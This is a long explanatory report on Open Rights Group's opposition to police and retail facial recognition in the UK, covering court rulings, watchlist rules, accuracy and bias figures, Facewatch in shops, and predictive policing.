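# Open Rights Group on facial recognition and algorithmic surveillance in the UK

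## Open Rights Group and the law on facial recognition in the UK

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British non-profit organisation, founded in 2005, that campaigns on privacy, free expression and other digital rights. Members' subscriptions, donations and grants fund its work. Much of its work on policing is part of a campaign against what it calls "pre-crime", meaning state action against people who have committed no offence but whom the authorities judge to be at risk of offending. Its *End Pre-Crime* page lists facial recognition among the campaign's targets, along with police databases of supposed gang members, social media mining, and Prevent, the government's programme for people it thinks may be drawn into terrorism. ORG wants a moratorium on policing technology that, in its view, amplifies "systemic oppression".

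Facial recognition fits the pre-crime label only loosely, since the police mostly use it to look for people already suspected of an offence or wanted by a court. ORG criticises it more directly under the heading of mass surveillance, objecting that the cameras generate sensitive biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person) and have disproportionately misidentified younger Black men.

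ORG often works with other groups. It coordinates Safety Not Surveillance, a coalition founded in June 2024 that campaigns on police and border technology. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* names ORG among 12 groups that signed a joint statement in 2026 on the limits a new law should set. ORG was not a party to either of the two court cases that have shaped the existing law.

### Live, retrospective and handheld facial recognition

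Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that scans the faces of passers-by in real time and compares each with a watchlist, the set of face images it searches for. The Court of Appeal described the process in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a version that works in much the same way.

Officers first compile the watchlist, largely from custody photographs. South Wales Police's early lists held 400 to 800 people, while the Met's in 2023 and 2024 held roughly 10,000 to 17,000. The software converts each picture into a template, a string of numbers that describes the features of the face. When someone walks through the camera's view, the software detects their face, makes a template of it and compares it with each template on the watchlist, producing a similarity score for each comparison.

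If a score passes the match threshold, the system alerts an officer. The police can choose the threshold. A low setting produces more false alerts, in which the person flagged is not the one on the watchlist, while a high setting misses more of the people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police used 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024, according to the judgment on its policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). These are points on the software's own scale, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the match is right.

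Officers near the camera then compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention, but officers are generally expected to engage with the person once they have checked the match.

If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs their face on the operator's screen. The Met may keep the video for up to 31 days, but it must delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

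Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) is used after an event. An investigator takes a face from CCTV, a phone video or a photograph and searches for it among stored images, usually custody pictures. The police have had a national tool for this since 2014. They run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database alone, a figure the Home Office gave in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

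In operator-initiated facial recognition (OIFR), an officer who wants to identify someone photographs them with a handheld device and checks the face against a database, without a watchlist drawn up for the occasion. LFR cameras, by contrast, scan everyone who passes to find a few people the police already want.

### How much the police use it

By December 2025 ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition (LFR), according to the Home Office. Statewatch's *England*, a June 2026 survey by a group that monitors civil liberties, lists 14. Computer Weekly put the number that month at 13 of 43. Both counts include every force that has ever used LFR, so they exceed the number using it at any one time. Essex Police, which is on Statewatch's list, suspended its system in March 2026 over accuracy and bias, and Cambridgeshire used vans borrowed from Bedfordshire. In January 2026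 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 LFR vans in addition to an earlier ten, enough for every force to have one.

Scanning is heaviest in London. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, says the Met scanned 4.2 million people's faces in 2025. That figure probably counts scans rather than separate people, because a system that deletes its templates cannot identify repeat scans of the same person. The Home Office attributes 962 Met arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 to LFR.

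The Met has also moved from vans to fixed cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it mounted cameras on lampposts and monitored them remotely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest from October, reports that they will start on Oxford Street in December. The Met first used LFR to police a protest in May 2026, at the "Unite the Kingdom" march organised by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson.

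Handheld checks (OIFR) are newer, and only two forces were using them in December 2025. In November 2026 the Met announced a trial with 100 officers, which Privacy International (2026), a privacy charity, says will last six months. Statewatch had already mentioned a handheld trial by the Met in June. CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-matching software, says the app draws on about one million custody photographs, and that officers must explain why they are taking the picture but do not need the person's consent. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, and that the app lets officers get round this by pointing a camera. It wants the police to halt new deployments until Parliament has legislated.

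### The "patchwork" of existing law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. The Home Office calls the present legal arrangement a "patchwork", and campaigners sometimes go too far by calling the technology unregulated.

Under the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions, the police have a basic power to obtain and use information, including photographs, to prevent and detect crime. The courts have found that the police's power to compile watchlists comes partly from the common law and partly from statutes on photographing people under arrest.

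Other laws limit that power. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life. Police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and when necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. Articles 10 and 11 protect expression and assembly in similar terms, which matters when police use cameras near a protest. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats face templates as sensitive data and requires forces to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider whether a policy might have a discriminatory effect.

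Police guidance, some national and some written by individual forces, provides the practical detail. The Home Office concedes that someone in Croydon who wanted to understand the legal basis for LFR on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's local policy, legal documents and impact assessments. The rules on DNA and fingerprints are easier to find because the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets out when the police may take, keep and use them. The rules on facial images give officers more discretion and have no dedicated statutory oversight. Ministers maintain that the police can already use facial recognition lawfully, but they consider the framework too confusing for much wider use and have promised a new law.

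In the meantime, police use of facial recognition depends heavily on policies that forces write themselves. The central question in both leading cases was therefore whether a force's policy was precise enough to count as "law" under Article 8.

### *Bridges*: the police lose in South Wales

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's cameras twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was on no watchlist. With support from Liberty, the human rights organisation, he sued the force. The Divisional Court dismissed his claim in 2019, and he appealed on five grounds. The Court of Appeal's summary of *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020) gives the unanimous result of 11 August 2020:

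- Ground 1, whether the interference with his privacy was in accordance with the law. Bridges won. There was no clear guidance on where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, and this left them too much discretion.
- Ground 2, whether the interference was proportionate. Bridges lost. The judges set the potentially great benefits of the system against an effect on him that they considered minor.
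- Ground 3, the data protection impact assessment. Bridges won, because the force had written it on the footing that the cameras did not infringe Article 8 at all.
- Ground 4, whether the force had the "appropriate policy document" that the 2018 Act calls for. Bridges lost. Both deployments took place before the Act came into force, so the court had no need to decide the point.
- Ground 5, the equality duty. Bridges won. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that they had seen no clear evidence that it was.

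South Wales Police lost on three grounds and did not appeal further. A force could fix each of those faults with better paperwork and some testing, though the case is often remembered as a defeat for facial recognition. The ruling on proportionality is a harder problem for campaigners. The court held that the effect on a passer-by who is not on the watchlist is negligible, and that it carries no more weight because many others are affected in the same way. Objections to *mass* surveillance depend on the number of people affected making a difference. The Met's current policy is closer to the campaigners' position on this point than the court's ruling was, because officers must treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people's rights it affects.

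### *Thompson and Carlo*: the Met wins

On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother, who was on a Metropolitan Police watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge that May.

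The Met then rewrote its policy, and the new version took effect on 11 September 2024. The force paid Thompson a settlement, and the two claimants changed their case to challenge the new policy instead. When the court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, it therefore did not rule on the policy under which officers had stopped Thompson.

The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use LFR, but argued that its policy gave officers so much discretion over where to use it that the policy lacked the quality of law. The test was whether that discretion was so broad that its scope depended in practice on the will of the people exercising it. Holgate and Farbey held that it was not, because the policy links why the police are using the cameras, whom they are looking for, and where they use them.

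Officers may deploy LFR only at a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The purpose of the deployment determines who may be on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, it may include people whom the local command suspects of the types of offence that made the place a hotspot, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and certain offenders under court orders or other restrictions. In South Wales, it had not been clear who could be put on a watchlist. The cameras must be in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres. A senior officer must also be satisfied that the deployment is proportionate, and must refuse it if less intrusive methods would be enough.

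The claimants' best point concerned the definition of a crime hotspot, which is an area some 300 to 500 metres across where either the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Every command has a top quarter, however safe its streets. Because an area can qualify in two ways, as much as half of a command's territory could in principle count, even before access routes are added. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the policy allows LFR across the vast majority of London. The judges refused to admit that evidence because, they said, the geographical reach of the cameras did not bear on whether the policy was law, so they did not test the campaigners' estimate. They did reject the argument that the police could pick any crowded place, since the policy selects areas by crime and many busy parts of London do not qualify.

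They also did not object that some people on a hotspot watchlist, such as those wanted by the courts, need not have any connection with the area. They reasoned that once a camera is lawfully scanning a street for some people, adding others to the list intrudes no further on everyone else. That is true for passers-by whom the system does not match, but less obviously so for someone like Thompson, because a longer list gives the software more faces to mistake a person for.

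The High Court's ruling covers only the Met's policy on overt LFR. It does not settle whether handheld checks, retrospective searches or other forces' policies are lawful. The claimants did not argue that the Met's use was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, and the judges described the submissions on race discrimination as "thin". Page (2026) likewise finds in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

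The judgment on the Met's policy may not be final either. On the day it was issued, Big Brother Watch said that Thompson was seeking to appeal and began raising money for the costs. It is unconfirmed whether the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the case. Unless a higher court overturns the decision, the Met can go on using LFR under its 2024 policy.

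## The argument against live facial recognition by police

In May 2023, the morning after South Wales Police used live facial recognition around a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff, Open Rights Group published *Don’t use Beyonce to normalise live facial recognition*. In it, programme manager Sophia Akram argued that people should be able to walk down a street without the police identifying them. She added that the software makes more mistakes with people of colour and the young, and that police would soon use it well beyond special events.

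ORG was also secretariat to a cross-party group on digital rights in the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. The group discussed facial recognition on 3 February and 28 June 2023. Ed Bridges spoke in February, and Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch spoke at both meetings. Their arguments overlap with ORG's, but they spoke for themselves, as guests.

### Scanning without suspicion

Akram objects on principle that people on the street should have "a full expectation of privacy". Stone made the argument more fully in June, according to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. Police normally suspect someone before putting them under surveillance, but with LFR they scan everyone who passes and only then find out whether they have a reason to be interested in any of them.

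The police can answer that they do start with suspicion, since they draw up the watchlist beforehand. Stone responded, correctly, that watchlists extend beyond suspects. In *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), Essex Police's authorising officer gives criteria that cover missing people and anyone who presents a risk of harm to themselves or others. But a broad watchlist is a separate problem from scanning the crowd, and a force could fix it by shortening the list.

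Chief Inspector Scott Lloyd, who put the police case in June, stressed that the system immediately deletes the image and template of anyone it does not match. This is a good answer to the fear that police are building a record of everyone's movements, but a weaker one to Stone's objection to the scan itself. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) adds that LFR is often less intrusive than other ways of finding someone. That may be true for the wanted person, but the comparison leaves out everyone else who is scanned in the street.

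ORG also wants police to judge necessity and proportionality case by case, and police say they already do. At the June meeting, Lee Jones, chief executive to the South Wales Police and Crime Commissioner, gave a Harry Styles concert as an example. He said the audience was young, the event might attract sex offenders or terrorists, and missing people might turn up because everyone wanted to be there. Those reasons apply to almost any big pop concert, so even if an officer authorises each deployment separately, it is hard to see which concert would be refused.

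### Arrests and the Croydon pilot

The police's main reply is that the cameras catch people. Lloyd reported 75 arrests from 70 deployments in South Wales. In London, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) reports a total of more than 1,400 arrests, with over 1,000 people charged or cautioned. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the Met's arrests in 2025 at 1,010, from more than 3.5 million scans. That is roughly one arrest for every 3,500 faces scanned, and the rate is lower if Big Brother Watch's higher count of scans is right.

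The Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, is the police's most detailed example. The Metropolitan Police put cameras at both ends of the high street and switched them on for 24 operations. These led to 173 arrests, which took about 100 hours of scanning at the rate given in the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Officers arrested a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years.

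The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%. The pilot's design cannot show that the cameras caused this. It had no similar area for comparison, and the Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Crime often falls anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. The Met had already used LFR there, so the earlier period was not free of the cameras. Each operation also brought extra officers to the high street, and their presence alone may have deterred some offenders.

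The arrests may have helped, particularly as 61% of the offences behind them took place in Croydon. To find out how much, the Met would need to compare similar high streets with and without cameras, ideally choosing at random which ones get them. University of Cambridge researchers examined LFR's effect on crime in Essex. Big Brother Watch says they found no noticeable impact during or after deployments, although Essex used vans rather than fixed cameras.

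### Fingerprints, consent and protest

Akram asked readers to imagine having to give fingerprints on the way to the shops, or DNA on the way to work. Open Rights Group's *UK Facial Recognition* records that Bridges had made a similar comparison in February, complaining that nobody had consented. He said that a face template is closer to a fingerprint than to a photograph, and that people would object if police took fingerprints on the high street on the off chance of finding a criminal.

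Police do not generally need consent to look for suspects, so the lack of consent is a weak objection on its own. Comparing live facial recognition to fingerprinting also brings in things people dislike about fingerprinting that the cameras avoid, such as having to stop, being handled by an officer, and leaving a record behind. A closer comparison would be a pavement that read everyone's fingerprints as they walked and deleted them a moment later. People who would accept that pavement should probably accept the cameras too, but deletion does not address the concerns of those who would still object. The ease of scanning makes it less intrusive for each person, but it also lets police scan far more people, since no force could stop 470,000 people in Croydon to take their fingerprints.

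Bridges also worried about the cameras' effect on protest. They scanned him for the second time at a demonstration against an arms fair, and he said this made people feel like criminals and could keep them away in future. Lloyd told the June meeting that South Wales Police had not used LFR on protesters, but the force did not rule it out. The Met has since used it at a march.

Protesters cannot see the watchlist, so although the police may reply that peaceful protesters who are not on it have nothing to fear, protesters have to trust the people who compiled it. Nobody knows how many people stay away from protests because of LFR. Neither Bridges's account of his own experience nor a survey that Essex researchers carried out around deployments measured attendance. The survey asked about support for LFR and found that privacy concerns were the main obstacle to it.

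### One false alert in 60,000, or 90% of matches?

In June 2023 Stone called a reported rate of one false alert in 60,000 faces misleading, and said 90% of matches were false. A month earlier, Big Brother Watch's *Use of facial recognition surveillance at Beyonce gig an outrage say campaigners* (2023) had described the South Wales system as "around 90% inaccurate", citing the force's own statistics.

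The police calculate their percentage by dividing false alerts by the number of people scanned, while the campaigners divide them by the total number of alerts. Suppose cameras scan 600,000 people and produce ten false alerts, or one per 60,000 people. If the system also correctly flags 90 people, 10% of its 100 alerts are false. If it correctly flags only one, ten of its 11 alerts are false, or 91%. The second percentage is higher because the system recognised fewer wanted people, although it is equally likely to mistake an innocent passer-by in both cases.

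Stone blamed the gap on watchlists that included people who should not have been on them. That cannot explain the gap, because correctly identifying someone who was wrongly listed still counts as a correct match.

The two error rates, 90% of alerts and one false alert per 60,000 faces scanned, also cannot both describe all of the South Wales deployments up to June 2023. Lloyd's figure of 75 arrests implies at least 75 correct alerts, assuming each arrest followed one. If 90% of alerts were false, there were at least 675 false ones. At one per 60,000, the force would have needed to scan at least 40 million faces, and Wales has only about three million people. The 90% figure probably reflects earlier deployments with a much higher error rate.

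More recent counts are much more favourable to the police. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about ten people, from more than three million faces in the Met's annual report to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for "last year", also from more than three million faces. By contrast, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a British Transport Police pilot in which the only alert was wrong.

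| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts as a share of all alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 1% at most, given 962 arrests | BBC News; Metropolitan Police |
| Met, Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 1 | Under 1%, given 173 arrests | Metropolitan Police |
| Essex, to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | 4 | About 1% of 350 | Jennings |
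| British Transport Police, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 100% | Big Brother Watch |

The percentages for the Met are based on the assumption that each arrest followed a correct alert. For South Wales, Voice.cymru's *Smile you're on camera* reports that police scanned hundreds of thousands of faces at Cardiff concerts and got one positive alert, which did not lead to an arrest. Whatever the error rate, that is a poor result for so much scanning.

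Police also point out that an officer checks every match, but the check does not always keep officers from stopping the wrong person. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false LFR alert, and in Croydon officers quickly let the one misidentified person go. In Essex, however, officers approached the wrong person after at least three of the four false alerts. Stone described a Black 14-year-old in Romford, east London, whom plainclothes officers surrounded on his way home from school. They asked for his fingerprints and identification, and he tried to prove who he was with his school tie.

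### Who bears the errors

Akram argued that the software is less accurate for people of colour and for younger people, and that young Black men had suffered disproportionately from misidentification. To test this, it helps to separate missed matches, where the police lose a chance to find someone on the watchlist, from false alerts, which can lead officers to stop the wrong person. ORG's concern about innocent people is about false alerts.

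Most of the recent evidence comes from Essex, where police use software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force suspended live facial recognition on 26 August 2025, and this became public in March 2026 through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Jennings links the suspension to three false alerts in the preceding nine days, while the force's later account gives more weight to a Cambridge study. One of the three alerts scored 75 when the match threshold was 55, so a slightly higher threshold would not have prevented it.

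In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the threshold Essex Police used, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women and Black people more often than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist had passed the camera, the system would have recognised about ten more Black people than white people.

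The software missed Black people less often than white people, so a Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught. This is close to the reverse of ORG's claim. It is still unequal treatment, and serious if police use the system every week, but it does not mean that more innocent Black people were stopped.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the same company's software on footage from four deployments in London and one in South Wales in 2022. It found an overall recognition rate of 89%, ranging from 94% for Black men to 86% for white men. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance. The two studies agree more than the headlines suggested, since both found the software best at recognising Black men, by broadly similar margins, though only Cambridge found a clear statistical difference. The much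 lower recognition rate in Chelmsford may be due to different conditions, since the NPL's results varied from 84% at Oxford Circus to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

The NPL also found no significant demographic difference in false alerts at Essex's threshold of 55. At thresholds of 50 or below, fairness depended on the size of the watchlist and other settings. The overall rate of false alerts also rose with the size of the watchlist, from one per 57,000 people with 1,800 faces on the list to one per 5,700 with 18,000. Stone had warned about this in 2023.

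Forces can use these results to defend a particular setting, but only while they keep to it. Lloyd said police might accept lower accuracy if intelligence justified looking for a particular target. In advice to Essex, Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, also allowed for a threshold below 50 in cases of exceptional need.

Real and staged deployments have produced too few false alerts for firm conclusions about race, but the few recorded are not reassuring. The Cambridge test produced six, four of them involving Black people. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that Black people accounted for 536 of 2,251 observations, or 23.8%. If each observation had the same chance of producing a false alert, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 3% of the time. This calculation is less reliable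 because the same actors walked past repeatedly, and the researchers called their finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

In the Met's annual figures, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant and stressed that the sample was small. The claim about significance is hard to accept without knowing the ethnic mix of the people scanned. Even if 40% of them had been Black, far above the Black share of London's population, eight or more of the ten errors would involve Black people by chance only about 1% of the time.

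The software may be only part of the explanation. A watchlist with many Black faces gives it more chances to mistake a Black passer-by for someone on the list, and Stone noted that police often use the technology in areas with large Black communities. Essex Police does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, which makes this hard to check.

Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) needs separate evidence because it uses different software and much larger collections of images. In December 2025 the Home Office identified bias in the algorithm used to search the Police National Database. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, also describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The Met's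 clean record on arrests after false LFR alerts therefore does not show how safe RFR is, nor does the error in the burglary case show that the live cameras are biased.

Essex resumed LFR in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement of 353,000 scans without a false match. At Essex's previous rate, that many scans would have produced about 0.5 false alerts on average, so it is too early to say that the system has improved.

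### From concerts to everyday policing

When Akram wrote in 2023, police mostly used LFR at special events such as football matches and the King's coronation. She noted that Chris Philp, then policing minister, wanted it in everyday policing, including on officers' body-worn cameras. She called this a "slippery slope" that could end with LFR on any public camera.

The first part of that prediction has come true. Police now use LFR on ordinary shopping days, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cites the Croydon results in support of fixed cameras in the West End. In the same announcement, a Westminster councillor says the council will embrace AI as it improves its CCTV network. The slippery slope argument has an obvious basis here, because the police count the arrests from each deployment and use them to argue for more.

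Some politicians' ambitions go further than the present system. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* quotes the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on her earlier vision for part of the criminal justice system, in which "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times".

Croydon's cameras worked only while officers were present, a much more limited use than continuous scanning on every CCTV network. The government replies that wider use can be acceptable under better rules, and the Home Office promises an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). More cameras do not by themselves prove that any particular deployment is unjustified. ORG warns that police and ministers could approve hundreds of individually reasonable deployments without ever deciding whether they want the combined result.

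### If the cameras never made a mistake

ORG's argument about unequal errors would not apply to a perfectly accurate system. Such a system would not lead officers to stop a schoolboy by mistaking him for someone else, and it would recognise everyone on a watchlist equally well. Police might still stop some groups more often because they put more of them on the watchlist, which better software could not fix.

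The privacy argument would still apply if LFR made no mistakes, because it doesn't depend on them. Bridges's worry about protest might become stronger, since demonstrators have more reason to fear a camera that always recognises people. Wider use would also be easier to justify. Concerns about accuracy kept LFR off the streets of Essex for more than seven months, and a force with a flawless system would not have that reason to stop.

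Evidence of errors and bias has been campaigners' most effective way to make police change their practices, but better software can weaken that argument. The remaining disagreement is over whether a scan harms someone the police are not looking for if they delete the data immediately. The Court of Appeal considered that effect negligible in *Bridges*, even when many people experience it. ORG's case for privacy depends on rejecting that view, or on showing that the ability to check every face in a street changes public life in ways that are not apparent from one person's brief scan.

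## Shops, crime prediction and other biometric checks

Shops also use live facial recognition, and most of the objections to police use apply more strongly to shops. A supermarket using it scans every customer who comes in, much as a police van scans everyone who passes. But shop staff supply most of the faces on the watchlist, and they can include people who have not been charged, convicted or even reported to the police.

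ORG has said little in its own name about facial recognition in shops. Its known position comes mainly from joint letters, such as one it signed in August 2021. Big Brother Watch made the main complaint to the regulator about retailers.

### How a shopper gets on the list

Many of these shops buy their system from a company called Facewatch. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's cameras were in more than 100 shops, including branches of Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar. Sainsbury's planned to increase the number of its shops using Facewatch from 55 to more than 200 by Christmas 2026.

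The law firm AWO described the system in detail in a 2022 complaint for Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. The complaint also covered the Southern Co-operative, a supermarket chain that used Facewatch in 35 of its 200 shops, according to ITPro's *Southern co-operative faces legal complaint for facial recognition CCTV*. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post with no named author, summarises what AWO found.

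When staff or guards suspect someone, they upload a report with the date, a photograph, the person's name if they know it, and a short summary of what happened. Facewatch converts the photograph into a face template and adds it to a national database of "subjects of interest", people it describes as reasonably suspected of crime or disorder. Police forces that have an agreement with Facewatch can also add people.

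Each shop then gets a local selection from the database. In 2022 Facewatch shared reports with subscribing shops up to eight miles away in London, and up to 46 miles away in very rural areas. A circle with an eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of the area of Greater London. One guard's suspicion can therefore lead staff across much of the city to look out for someone they know nothing about beyond the database entry.

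Facewatch has since tightened some of its rules. Big Brother Watch's *Shops' use of live facial recognition* notes that an earlier policy let shops list people for anti-social behaviour. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said in 2022 that the company kept images of repeat offenders for one year after their last offence, instead of two, and images of ordinary shoppers for five days.

The Met's rules on who may go on a watchlist, and for how long, are still much stricter.

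### Accurate matches, false accusations

Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy for a process in which two algorithms compare the faces and a person then checks the result. The figure only covers whether a face matches a watchlist entry, so someone could be correctly matched to an entry that is false.

In April 2025, staff at a B&M in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had bought one item on that visit, a £7 packet of cat treats. In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, a retired man from Chester, to leave. He had to make a formal request for his data before he learned that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident.

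More accurate software would not have helped either man. The objection that police cameras misidentify people weakens as the matching improves, but in shops much of the problem is how people get on the watchlist.

Staff can also pick out the wrong person after a correct alert. Sainsbury's said its staff did this when they ejected Warren Rajah, who was not on a watchlist, from a shop in south London. In August 2026 the software itself seems to have mistaken another customer, Matt Arnold, for a shoplifter. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that the company suspended the system in that shop.

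These cases do not show how often shops accuse the wrong person. People may never find out that they are on the list, and those who are told to leave may not complain.

### The legal basis and the remedies

The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, so a shopper cannot rely on Article 8 against a supermarket as Bridges did against South Wales Police, but shops must comply with data protection law. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* explains that an organisation using biometric data to identify people needs both a lawful basis and a further condition for processing sensitive data.

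Facewatch's lawful basis is a "legitimate interest" in preventing crime, which it must balance against shoppers' privacy. The further condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The 2022 complaint noted that shops could report people under categories such as verbal abuse, "urban explorer" and "other", none of which necessarily involves breaking the law.

In February 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told Facewatch that the company had breached data protection law in eight respects, including the rules on fairness, storage and the rights of children. The ICO closed the case in March 2023 without enforcement action. In a blog post that month, *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime*, it described innovative ways of helping businesses prevent crime as a benefit to society.

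Facewatch announced that the ICO had found its products "fully compliant" with the law, but later deleted the statement, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. Facewatch maintains that it operates lawfully and that thieves are not "innocent shoppers", but this does not address the case of Long, whom the shop had wrongly recorded as a thief.

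A shopper who suspects a mistake can ask Facewatch for their data, ask it to correct the entry, complain to the ICO or sue. Asking for the data can be awkward. Rajah had to send the company his passport and a photograph of his face to establish that he was not on its list. Clayton rang the number on the shop's Facewatch poster and got a recording telling him to send an email. Sainsbury's offered Rajah a £75 voucher, and B&M offered Long a £25 voucher.

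### The retailers' case

Retailers cite theft and staff safety as reasons for using facial recognition. Briefly's *Sainsbury's to trial facial recognition to catch shoplifters* reports that the company's chief executive, Simon Roberts, spoke of "rising abuse, anti-social behaviour and violence" when announcing a trial in London and Bath.

In a parliamentary speech in June 2025, the Liberal Democrat MP Vikki Slade gave examples from Dorset (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She said a shoplifter had told one worker, "I know where you live." Another retailer had CCTV, headsets, alarms, panic buttons and number plate cameras, but found that offenders did not fear the police.

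This is a serious argument, because ordinary CCTV mostly helps after a theft, and only if the police act on it, whereas a facial recognition alert warns staff when someone with a record of violence walks in. It supports listing violent and persistent offenders more strongly than listing everyone a guard suspects of taking something.

Sainsbury's says logged incidents fell by 46% where it used the system. Like the Met's figures for Croydon, this is weak evidence that the system reduced crime, because there is no comparison. Some thieves may also have moved to nearby shops.

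### From the shop to the police

Facewatch is building closer links with the police. In July 2026 it said it would soon alert them, in an average of four seconds, when its system matched one of the "worst offenders". On 23 October it began live testing of Facewatch Live, a free platform that gathers incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files and sends them to participating forces. It can also share data with Opal, a national police intelligence unit. Facewatch declined to say which forces, or how many, are taking part.

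Shops have always been able to give the police pictures of a theft, and a well-organised file might help an officer pursue a case they would otherwise drop. Carlo objects in Big Brother Watch's *TechRadar* (2026) that the police could search thousands of shop photographs for a match with grainy CCTV without the people photographed knowing. She cites an ICO investigation into the Met's use of a similar system, which found that officers had used it without authorisation and unlawfully shared the personal information of three children. The police were responsible for those failures, so stricter rules for shops alone would not prevent them.

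Tesco has chosen retrospective facial recognition (RFR) for 3,000 shops, along with a crime intelligence platform called Auror, according to Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2026). RFR avoids live alerts and the hurried confrontations that can follow them, but customers could still be falsely accused, and at that scale they will find it harder to shop elsewhere.

The law has treated police and private use of facial recognition separately. The Home Office's 2025 consultation covered only law enforcement. In *Two cameras two rules*, Page (2026) argued that the new law should also cover private bodies, because they too scan people in public places. In the Commons in June 2025, the independent MP Shockat Adam proposed a ban on police use of live facial recognition. He cited Danielle Horan, whom staff had escorted out of two Home Bargains shops, although his ban would not have applied to either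 shop.

### Predicting crime from police records

Carlo calls Facewatch a "pre-crime" system, though its list consists of people accused of past incidents. The term better fits predictive policing, which uses data and algorithms to estimate who may offend or where crime may occur. Amnesty International found that at least 33 UK police forces had used such tools, 32 to predict where crime may occur and 11 to assess individuals, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*.

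In May 2025 ORG called for a ban on predictive policing. *Why ‘Predictive’ Policing Must be Banned* argues that police records reflect decades of discriminatory policing, so an algorithm that learns from them will "amplify" the bias.

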